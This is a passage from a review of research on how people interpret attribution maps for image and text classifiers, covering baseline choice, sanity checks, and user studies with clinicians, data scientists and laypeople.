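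Without the hand, the score would fall to zero in the first network and stay the same in the second, although someone who sees two equally coloured patches might expect it to fall by half. Readers who know this can still use the map to find patches worth testing, but they have to cover the hand and run the network again to learn what the hand contributes.

### Black pixels and the choice of baseline

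Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to an empty black corner of an X-ray because the corner matches the black baseline. In full, its formula for pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

where F is the class score and t moves the picture gradually from the baseline b to the image x. Every other black pixel also receives zero, even if the classifier relies on it.

A tiny invented classifier shows what can go wrong. It detects the edge of a fish's pupil by subtracting the brightness of one pixel, p, from the brightness of its neighbour, q:

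F = q − p

Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the image, p is black and q is white, so the score is 1. The score's sensitivity is always −1 to p and +1 to q, so the integral is easy to calculate.

| Baseline | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 |
| Mid-grey | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 |
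| White | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 |

With the usual black baseline, the map is blank over the pupil, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored it. In fact, painting the pupil white would lower the score from 1 to 0. The three maps differ because each divides up the change in score from a different baseline, and none contains an error. In each row the attributions add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, as the method guarantees.

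A reader who knows the formula will draw no conclusion from a blank area of the map where the image is black. She can ask for a second map with a white baseline or edit the image. This matters in medicine, for instance, because air looks dark on a chest X-ray, and a dark area without the usual lung markings can be a sign of a collapsed lung.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

All of these methods depend on the trained network, through its weights or, for LIME, only through its outputs, so their maps seem likely to reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change drastically.

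Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same until the randomisation reached the layers nearest the image. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the object's outline because the formula multiplies the sensitivities by the pixel values, which leaves the image visible in the map.

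In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but cannot learn what a handwritten zero looks like. Some methods still produced maps that clearly traced the digit. The researchers compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a classifier.

A reader who knows these results should give little weight to a crisp outline. If the map traces the tench from nose to tail, the outline may come from the photograph, so it is poor evidence that the network recognises the fish by its shape. The reader should also avoid Guided Backpropagation when the question is what a particular network has learned. The later study of planted shortcuts supports this, since Guided Backpropagation produced the most similar maps for sound and defective models.

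Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is reliable. A method that produced new random noise for every network would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did. Grad-CAM's result therefore rules out one serious fault but does not show that its maps are faithful.

### Do professionals understand their tools?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools. One was SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features according to a rule from game theory. The other tool plots generalised additive models, which predict by adding up a separate curve for each feature. The data came from a census table with features such as age and education, and the study did not use image maps. Participants received a tutorial that outlined the mathematics and described the plots.

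The researchers first observed 11 people at a large technology company. The researchers had planted problems in the data, for instance by setting the age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000. This produced a spike at 38 in the plot for age, but only four participants questioned it. One noticed that 38 had the strongest influence, could not explain why, and decided that it made sense. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

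In a survey, the researchers asked 197 people with machine learning experience what the scores on the plots' axes represented. For plots of a single prediction, 5.6% of participants explained the scores accurately, and for the other two types of plot only 1.9% did. About half did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. One participant in the earlier sessions admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason.

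Some survey participants saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model.

In an exploratory analysis, people who read values off the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, which was sensible given the planted problems. Understanding the explanation may have made them more careful, but they may also have differed from the other participants in other ways, such as being more thorough. Every group got a tutorial, so the study can't show how much the tutorial helped. It does show that explaining the method to people is not enough to make them understand it.

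### Misreading a simple display

Some misreadings have little to do with the mathematics. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed participants sentences in which redder words supposedly had more influence on an AI's decision, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the AI. The researchers had told participants what the colour meant, so they only had to read it.

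In the first experiment, 50 people each rated randomly coloured words in 150 English reviews. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell for longer words. The researchers suggest that a longer word looks more important because it fills a larger coloured area.

Ratings were also higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Schuff and colleagues think that participants partly answered an easier question, how important the word would be to themselves. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why it would matter. This resembles belief projection, except that the display already showed the answer.

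The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 people and German sentences, and then with 60 people and colours calculated by Integrated Gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in both, but the effect of emotional meaning appeared only in the first experiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also found an effect of word length, using Wikipedia text and both random and SHAP values.

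In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues also replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same amount of space, and the effect of word length disappeared. Participants who saw colours knew the rule but still applied it unevenly, so improving the display may reduce this kind of error more than improving the instructions. The researchers did not test whether warning people about word length would work as well.

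These studies used text, but a similar error could occur with images. LIME gives each patch one weight, whatever its size, and the software colours the whole patch. If a large patch of water and a small patch of thumb have the same weight, they get the same shade, but the water may look more important because it covers more of the picture.

### Inferring what the explanation does not contain

A reader can also understand everything in an explanation and then infer something that isn't there. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this on 200 members of the public in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Participants saw four explanations of models that predict disease risk from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The explanations were charts, text, formulas and diagrams based on tabular data, not image maps.

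For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the information needed to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, one bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. The second statement claimed that a higher BMI would increase the predicted risk, but the length of a bar does not show whether a measurement raises or lowers the prediction.

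With the bar chart, 68% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly, compared with 85% for a plot of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied. They did much worse on the second kind, where the best result was 39%, for a sentence describing a change that would have led to a low-risk prediction. The coefficients in the paper imply about 20% for the bar chart and 24% for the plot, below the 33% expected from random guessing. So people most often over-interpreted the two explanations they understood best. People who drew unsupported conclusions from the bar chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

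Participants may simply have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer". It was the right answer to half of the questions but made up less than a quarter of the responses, perhaps because people expect a test question to have a definite answer. Someone reading a map at work usually wants a definite answer too, so the same reluctance could affect them.

Knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect on the scores in Xuan and colleagues' study. This was a weak test, because 158 of the 200 participants had little or no such knowledge and only seven claimed even moderate knowledge. Xuan and colleagues also did not vary what they told participants. The note beside each explanation said what the explanation showed, for instance that a higher bar meant a more important measurement. An obvious next step is to add a sentence about what the explanation does not show.

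Attribution maps are easy to over-interpret in this way. When a map highlights the fingers for "tench", a reader might conclude that the network responds to skin colour, or that it would change its answer if the hand were missing. Neither conclusion follows from the map. Someone who knows the method should notice this more easily, but the studies of data scientists and laypeople don't show whether they would.

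### When the highlighting is partly wrong

Knowing how a method can fail matters most when the map is inaccurate, and readers usually cannot check whether it is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people saw time-series graphs with heatmaps that the researchers had shifted sideways, by a different amount for each group. Each graph contained a peak or a valley that determined the simulated AI's answer, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. The heatmap was supposed to mark that peak or valley.

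These were graphs of invented data, chosen so that participants could not rely on subject knowledge or on recognizing everyday objects. Even a perfectly placed heatmap showed only the location, and participants had to work out for themselves that what mattered was the shape of the line there. The table shows the results of the 20 test questions and of a later request to describe the pattern the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

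| Overlap with the true location | Participants | Accuracy | Described the right pattern | Mentioned only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 9 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully further between 70% and 55%, probably because participants were already close to guessing at 70%. At 70%, the heatmap still covered most of the peak or valley and was only nine points out of place on a 200-point graph.

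With perfect heatmaps, participants' scores were split in a way the average doesn't show. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did little better than chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% accurate, nobody got more than 15 right. The less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule.

Some of the failures may have come from not knowing how the method works. The 23 people who mentioned only the heatmap seem to have treated the highlighting as the answer, when it only showed them where to look. Someone who expected the heatmap to be slightly misplaced could also have checked on either side of it for a peak or valley. The study did not give anyone this information, so the results cannot show whether it would have helped. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the worst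 heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

### Can people learn to read the maps better?

No published study appears to have taught one group how a particular attribution map is computed and then compared their accuracy with an untaught group's. The closest experiment taught people about the AI in more general terms.

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt. Participants had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, with help from an app that classified pictures of them. The experiment varied two things independently, which produced four groups:

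- whether the app also explained its classifications, with both attribution-based and example-based explanations
- whether participants received a lesson on how the AI worked.

People with explanations made better decisions and trusted the app more appropriately than people without them. Neither the lesson nor participants' existing knowledge of AI or of mushrooms had a detectable effect on performance.

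The sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected a substantial benefit if the lesson had helped everyone. If the groups were equal in size, about 205 people had the lesson and 205 did not. By the same formula as for the survey by Labarta and colleagues, that gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

But a lesson about explanations should mainly help people who see explanations, and comparing only those people leaves about 100 on each side. The smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect then rises to 0.39 standard deviations. The lesson was also about the AI, so it taught participants more about the model than about the explanation method. Someone can learn how a network classifies mushrooms without learning that a blank area on a Grad-CAM map may contain evidence against the label.

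It is also hard to credit the maps with the benefit of the explanations, because participants who had explanations saw both types together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* again found that explanations led to better decisions, among 328 art festival visitors who hunted mushrooms in an artificial forest. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues then tested the types of explanation separately with 501 people in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*. Similar example images improved decisions the most overall, and the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM maps might be less useful to ordinary users than expected. If the maps contributed little to the earlier result, a lesson on reading them would have had little effect.

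Teaching people about a model can also lead them to ignore its correct suggestions. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

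A chatbot's suggestion is very different from a heatmap, and a short text is a weak form of teaching. But the result is a reason to measure sensitivity and specificity separately in any experiment that teaches people about attribution maps, because a lesson that is mostly warnings could make readers reject accurate maps along with misleading ones.

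## Do experts in the pictured subject judge the maps better than laypeople?

In the mushroom hunt by Leichtmann and colleagues, knowing about mushrooms had no more detectable effect on people's decisions than the lesson about AI. This is surprising because readers seem to need subject knowledge to judge whether a map highlights the right thing. A radiologist knows that a map for pneumonia should not highlight the shoulder, while a layperson may not know where pneumonia would appear in the picture.

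A reader who judges whether a map highlights the right thing is judging its alignment. A well-aligned map can still be unfaithful, and subject knowledge does not help the reader notice that. Researchers have to vary alignment and faithfulness separately to find out how each affects trust.

### Trust in models with aligned and unaligned maps

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, did this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which image classifiers to recommend. They worked on three tasks:

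- **Male or female monarch butterfly.** The researchers taught the students how to tell them apart, but not the doctors.
- **Monarch or viceroy butterfly.** The researchers taught both groups.
- **Pneumonia or collapsed lung on a chest X-ray.** The researchers taught neither group, since doctors learn this in medical school.

The butterfly lessons taught simple facts, such as that male monarchs have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins than females. In the butterfly task, the students were the experts and the doctors were the laypeople. The X-ray task reversed these roles. The two groups of experts belong to different professions, so if they respond in the same way, the likely reason is their subject knowledge.

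Participants classified each image themselves, then saw a model's explanation, which consisted of highlighted regions and a faithfulness score, and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The highlighting covered either a clearly relevant or a clearly irrelevant part of the image, and the score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Each task had four images, one for each combination of highlighting and score. The researchers told participants that every image involved a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

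The faithfulness score, or F-score, compares a network with a simpler formula that imitates it around one image, as LIME's linear formula does:

F = number of altered images z with |g(z) − f(z)| < δ / total number of altered images

Here f is the network's output, g is the formula's output, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. If the two match on 95 of 100 altered versions of an X-ray, the score is 0.95. Participants learned how to interpret the score before they began. But in the experiment, the researchers used hand-drawn highlighting and made-up scores.

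The table shows how much each property raised the average rating. An asterisk marks the effects that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Group and task | Knew the subject? | Effect of alignment, high F-score | Effect of alignment, low F-score | Effect of high F-score, aligned map | Effect of high F-score, unaligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, male or female | No | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
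| Students, X-rays | No | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, male or female | Yes | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, X-rays | Yes | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| One group, monarch or viceroy | Yes | 1.63* | 1.47* | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Other group, monarch or viceroy | Yes | 1.25* | 0.95* | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment, and the data support this well. Alignment raised trust by about one to two points in every group that knew the subject, and hardly at all in the other groups. A short lesson on butterflies had much the same effect on the students as medical training had on the doctors. The written answers also support the conclusion. One doctor considered the heatmaps more important "than any F value stats". For the lungs, one student relied on the score because they could not tell whether the highlighting was correct.

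The paper's other conclusion, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, has much weaker support. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and that was for doctors looking at butterflies. On X-rays, a high F-score raised the students' trust by 0.32 points when the map was aligned and by 0.09 when it was not, but neither effect was significant. The sample was small, so a real effect is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the larger effect runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

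Subject knowledge made both doctors and students pay much more attention to alignment, but it barely changed their attention to faithfulness. Averaged over aligned and unaligned maps, the F-score's effect on doctors' trust was about 0.6 points for butterflies, which they knew nothing about, and 0.5 for X-rays. Its effect on students' trust was 0.2 points for X-rays and 0.3 for the butterflies they had learned about. When the map was aligned, a high F-score raised the doctors' trust on X-rays by 0.82 points, more than it raised the students'.

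The statistics contain some errors. The researchers ran 36 tests and lowered the significance threshold to account for them. They report the new threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014. The asterisks marking significant results are based on the correct figure. At 0.0001, three of the eight effects of alignment among experts would no longer count as significant, nor would the only effect marked significant among laypeople. The appendix also lists nearly identical test statistics for the doctors' alignment effects on X-rays and for those of one group in the monarch and viceroy task. The averages differ, so one set of statistics may have been copied by mistake.

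The paper's account of who counted as a layperson is also puzzling. According to the paper, the analysis kept only people who had misclassified all four images in a task. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in 16, yet the averages and p-values fit groups of 20 doctors and 22 students, nearly everyone. The researchers probably applied a looser rule than the one they describe. These problems don't undermine the finding about alignment, which appears in every group that knew the subject.

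Alignment may matter less outside the experiment, where maps are rarely so clearly right or wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured the overlap between the skin features that clinicians and an AI gave as reasons for a diagnosis. When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, greater overlap went with slightly greater trust. The correlation was 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15), so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. These explanations named features, so the result may not apply to heatmaps.

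Interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer scans, are consistent with Han and colleagues' results. One type of explanation increased the radiologists' confidence in the AI when it matched their own observations and reduced that confidence when it exposed the AI's errors.

### When is alignment a good reason to trust a model?

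Han and colleagues call the experts' reliance on alignment a bias and say that laypeople are right to focus on faithfulness. They argue that users should establish that an explanation is faithful before interpreting what it highlights. This order is sound, but a faithful map is not necessarily a reason to trust the model.

Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia from a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful map highlights the tag, which is a reason to reject the model. An unfaithful map might highlight the lung or the tag, but either way it would not show what the classifier relied on. Alignment should therefore matter a great deal, but only when the map is faithful.

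By this standard, the doctors were partly right. Alignment between the highlighting and the correct part of the lung raised their trust by 1.81 points when the F-score was high, which is reasonable. It still raised their trust by 1.11 points when the F-score was low, although it should have made no difference then, because a low score indicates that the highlighting has little to do with the model.

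The laypeople's one significant response to faithfulness is also hard to defend. Doctors who had not learned about butterflies rated a model 0.80 points higher when its unaligned map had a high F-score. This should have lowered their trust, because a high score meant that the model did use the irrelevant region. But they did not know which region was relevant, so they could learn from the score only how good the explanation was. They seem to have treated it as a sign of how good the model was.

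An expert who favours aligned maps can make two mistakes. If the pneumonia classifier relies on the tag but an unfaithful map highlights the lung, a radiologist may accept the map because it shows what she would have looked at. If a faithful map highlights the tag, she may decide that the map is broken and keep using the classifier. Belief projection could contribute to both mistakes, because a radiologist who expects the AI to use the same evidence she would will expect the map to highlight the lung.

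The experiment could not detect the second mistake. The paper refers sometimes to trust in the explanation and sometimes to trust in the model, but participants rated only the model. A low rating was the right response to a faithful, unaligned map, but participants could not record that they distrusted the map and would keep the model.

Readers rarely have a faithfulness score for each map, so they have to judge alignment without one. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the explanation method is faithful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the models under review are sound and half use a shortcut. A faithful map highlights the relevant region for 90% of the sound models and 10% of the shortcut models. An unfaithful map highlights it for 60% of both, perhaps because the object stands out in the picture.

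| Share of maps that are faithful | Chance the model is sound if the map is aligned | Chance the model is sound if the map is unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 10% |
| Half | 68% | 28% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

When half of the maps are faithful, 75% of the sound models and 35% of the others produce an aligned map, so 68% of aligned maps (75 of 110) come from sound models. Alignment is then useful evidence that a model is sound, though weaker than if every map were faithful. If no map is faithful, alignment is no evidence about the model.

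The calculation also assumes that the expert knows which regions are relevant. A model may have found a useful sign that experts don't know about, much as the word "Chicago" was a useful clue to fake hotel reviews. When a map highlights regions the expert considers irrelevant, the best response is to test the model, for example by editing the image as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

Researchers also use alignment to judge maps. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of AI for detecting tears in the body's main artery, describes studies that used Grad-CAM to show that a model's predictions relied on anatomically plausible regions. According to the review, such maps do not provide a causal explanation, and none of the studies had tested whether explanations changed doctors' decisions.

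*Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of making maps for X-rays of the spine. Four radiologists marked the fractures on 27 images, and the researchers measured how much each map overlapped with the combined markings. Separate neural networks, trained to imitate an explanation method's maps, produced the maps with the greatest overlap.

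Those networks produce a map without calculating what led to the classifier's prediction, so the best-aligned maps had the least direct connection to that prediction. This may not matter if the map is meant to direct a doctor to a possible fracture, which was part of the aim, but it does if the doctor then takes the map as evidence that the classifier used the fracture in its prediction.

### Separating the AI's advice from the map

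Trust ratings do not show whether maps help doctors make better decisions. In a clinic, the map usually comes with the AI's suggested diagnosis, which can itself change the doctor's mind. To measure what the map adds, researchers have to compare doctors who see the suggestion alone with doctors who see both.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, made this comparison with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

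Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps as well.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with heatmaps. The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore reduced the drop by only about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have had no effect or may have prevented more than half of the drop.

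Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, describe a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Medical knowledge should have helped clinicians here, since checking whether the highlighted signs were relevant to pneumonia would have given them good reason to doubt the prediction.

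The doctors in Han and colleagues' study did lower their ratings of models with unaligned maps, but their task was easier because the highlighting was clearly right or wrong and the researchers asked directly whether to recommend the model. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were trying to diagnose a patient from several kinds of information. They may not have looked closely at the heatmap, or may have noticed the odd region without concluding that the prediction was unreliable. The published comparison also does not separate participants by skill in reading X-rays, so it cannot show whether specialists would have done better.

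Heatmaps had a clearer benefit in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for signs of a lung lesion, and all of them saw an AI's assessment. Those who also saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for the others (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.1 to 8.3 points). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased X-rays and the share of healthy X-rays that a radiologist identifies correctly.

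Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the heatmaps must have helped with the healthy X-rays. Accuracy on those works out to about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. Radiologists may have dismissed some false alarms after seeing that the AI had highlighted something harmless. That would be a good use of subject knowledge, but the experiment did not include less expert readers for comparison.

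### Radiologists and other physicians

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Participants received a suggested diagnosis for each of eight patients. For some patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. A radiologist had placed the arrows, so they always pointed to the right area, and the suggested diagnoses were always correct.

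The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the other physicians (p = 0.042) and by a statistically insignificant 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The researchers conclude that physicians without specialist training benefit considerably from the arrows.

This does not establish that the less expert group benefited more, because the gap of about 2 points between the two groups' benefits could easily be due to chance. Judging from the p-values, its standard error is about 3.5 points. Radiologists also had less room to improve. When the advice supposedly came from an AI and included arrows, they were right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, the arrows appeared to help radiologists substantially too.

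Because the advice was always correct, participants could get every case right by agreeing with it. The arrows may have helped them see the abnormality, or they may just have made the advice more persuasive. An experiment that includes wrong advice can separate these possibilities.

In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight patients with advice from a fictional AI called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two. Some participants saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists had prepared both types of explanation by hand.

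| ChestAId's advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Whether the advice was correct made a difference of 59 to 69 percentage points, while the type of explanation made a difference of at most 7.5 points. Boxes helped only when the advice was correct, but they led physicians to agree with it faster whether or not it was correct. This suggests that part of the benefit came from checking the advice less. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how the boxes compare with advice alone.

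When ChestAId's advice was correct, boxes improved the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists only if it reported high confidence, and that of radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Radiologists may have been more sceptical of a typical X-ray that came with a low confidence score. But the researchers had drawn the boxes more precisely and chosen more typical X-rays when confidence was high, so participants could have been responding to the explanation, the score, or both.

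Radiologists seemed better than other physicians at recognising good advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.39 points more useful. The explanations may have had nothing to do with this, since a radiologist can often tell from the X-ray alone that a diagnosis is wrong.

The table lists the comparisons in which the advice stayed the same and only highlighting was added. Figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

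| Study and advice | Readers | Effect of the advice alone | Further effect of highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Hospital clinicians | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | −11.3 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | Radiologists | Not measured | +4.7 |
| Gaube and colleagues, correct advice | Radiologists | Not measured | +3.4 (not significant) |
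| Gaube and colleagues, correct advice | Other physicians | Not measured | +5.7 |

The highlighting helped on average in every row, but only slightly, and the radiologists did not clearly gain more than the others. The studies used different tasks and measures of accuracy, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

How much experts gain may depend on the design of the map. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) varied the level of detail and the colouring of maps that physicians used to look for fractures in spinal X-rays. Physicians, particularly experienced ones, diagnosed fractures more accurately with maps of fine, low-level features than with maps of broader ones. In Pe and colleagues' follow-up, the fine maps highlight many small regions and the broad ones a few large areas. Experienced physicians may be better at telling which of the small regions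 matter.

A more recent study reports a large benefit for radiologists but has a weak design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about a quarter less time. The maps always came second, so the radiologists may have improved partly because they had already seen the images.

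### Paintings and unfamiliar numerals

Outside medicine, Schneider's *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (2026) compared people with different levels of art-historical knowledge. The maps came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The 33 participants saw seven artworks and marked the region that showed a named subject, such as a snake or the Virgin Mary. They then ranked maps from seven explanation methods by how well the maps matched those regions.

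The rankings did not differ significantly by level of knowledge of art history. People with basic knowledge preferred maps from the method CLIP Surgery, and those with more knowledge slightly preferred LeGrad. Based on the percentages in the paper, the first group had about 20 people and the second about 12. By the formula used earlier for the survey by Labarta and colleagues, a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Everyone reported at least some knowledge of art history, so the study did not include complete laypeople.

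The rankings also measured preference rather than accuracy. Participants compared each map with their own markings, which were sometimes wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, two other women support the head and feet of the dead Christ, and participants often marked them as the Virgin Mary too. Someone who made this mistake might rank a map that highlighted the wrong woman above one that highlighted only Mary, because it better matched their own markings.

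Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, measured accuracy and found a much larger effect of subject knowledge. They showed 96 English speakers how a network classified handwritten numerals. Half the numerals were familiar Arabic ones, and half came from Kannada, a language of southern India. Every participant judged both kinds, so differences between experts and laypeople in age, intelligence or training could not explain the result.

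The explanations were three similar images from the training data rather than attribution maps. Participants saw a standard version of each numeral before they began. They then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each of 42 classifications was correct. Ford and Keane counted a 4 or 5 as accepting the classification and a 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
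|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications accepted | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications rejected | 77% | 43% |

People accepted most correct classifications of both familiar numerals and unfamiliar Kannada ones, but were much worse at spotting errors in the Kannada numerals. They spent about 15 seconds on a wrong classification in either script, so they were not simply rushing the Kannada ones. Ford and Keane suggest that participants did not know how much a handwritten Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Participants' trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts.

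The gap is far larger than the one Nguyen and colleagues found between familiar and unfamiliar dog breeds, perhaps because someone who knows a numeral can read it in many people's handwriting.

Everyone in Ford and Keane's experiment saw the explanations, so the results do not show that familiarity helped people use them. Even without looking at any examples, a person who can read Arabic numerals will notice that the network has misclassified a 4 as a 9. A comparison of radiologists and laypeople reading maps would have the same problem. To show that radiologists use the maps better, an experiment would need to test both groups with and without maps and find that the maps improved the radiologists' accuracy more.

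## Does knowledge change confidence and accuracy to the same degree?

In Ford and Keane's experiment with numerals, a lack of subject knowledge made people less accurate without noticeably lowering their trust in the system. If other kinds of knowledge also affect confidence and accuracy differently, a reader's confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have understood a map.

*Knowing (Not) to Know*, a study of professionals working with AI, distinguishes two ways confidence can match performance. Calibration is how closely people's average confidence matches their average accuracy. Resolution is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution. An engineer deciding which readings of a map to double-check needs resolution, because calibration alone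 doesn't show which ones are likely to be wrong.

### The CUE experiment

Labarta and colleagues tested their CUE model in March 2025 on 455 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 16 images with heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. The heatmaps used three colour scales: BWR, which runs from blue through white to red; Coolwarm, a softer version of BWR; and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency. For each image, participants said whether the AI's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they had worked.

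Average accuracy was 51.4% and average confidence was 73%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the colour scales. In such a large sample, 51.4% is statistically distinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval about 50.5% to 52.3%), but it is only one more right answer per 70 images than guessing would give.

Participants accepted 69.6% of the correct predictions and 66.8% of the wrong ones, so whether a prediction was right had little effect on their answers. The reported accuracy is exactly the average of sensitivity (69.6%) and specificity (33.2%), which suggests that half of the predictions were correct. If so, participants accepted about 68% of all predictions.

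Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give a particular answer. It assumes that each image leaves the reader with an impression of how right the prediction looks, and that the reader answers "correct" when this impression passes some cutoff. The impressions vary along a bell curve for correct predictions and along another for wrong ones. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

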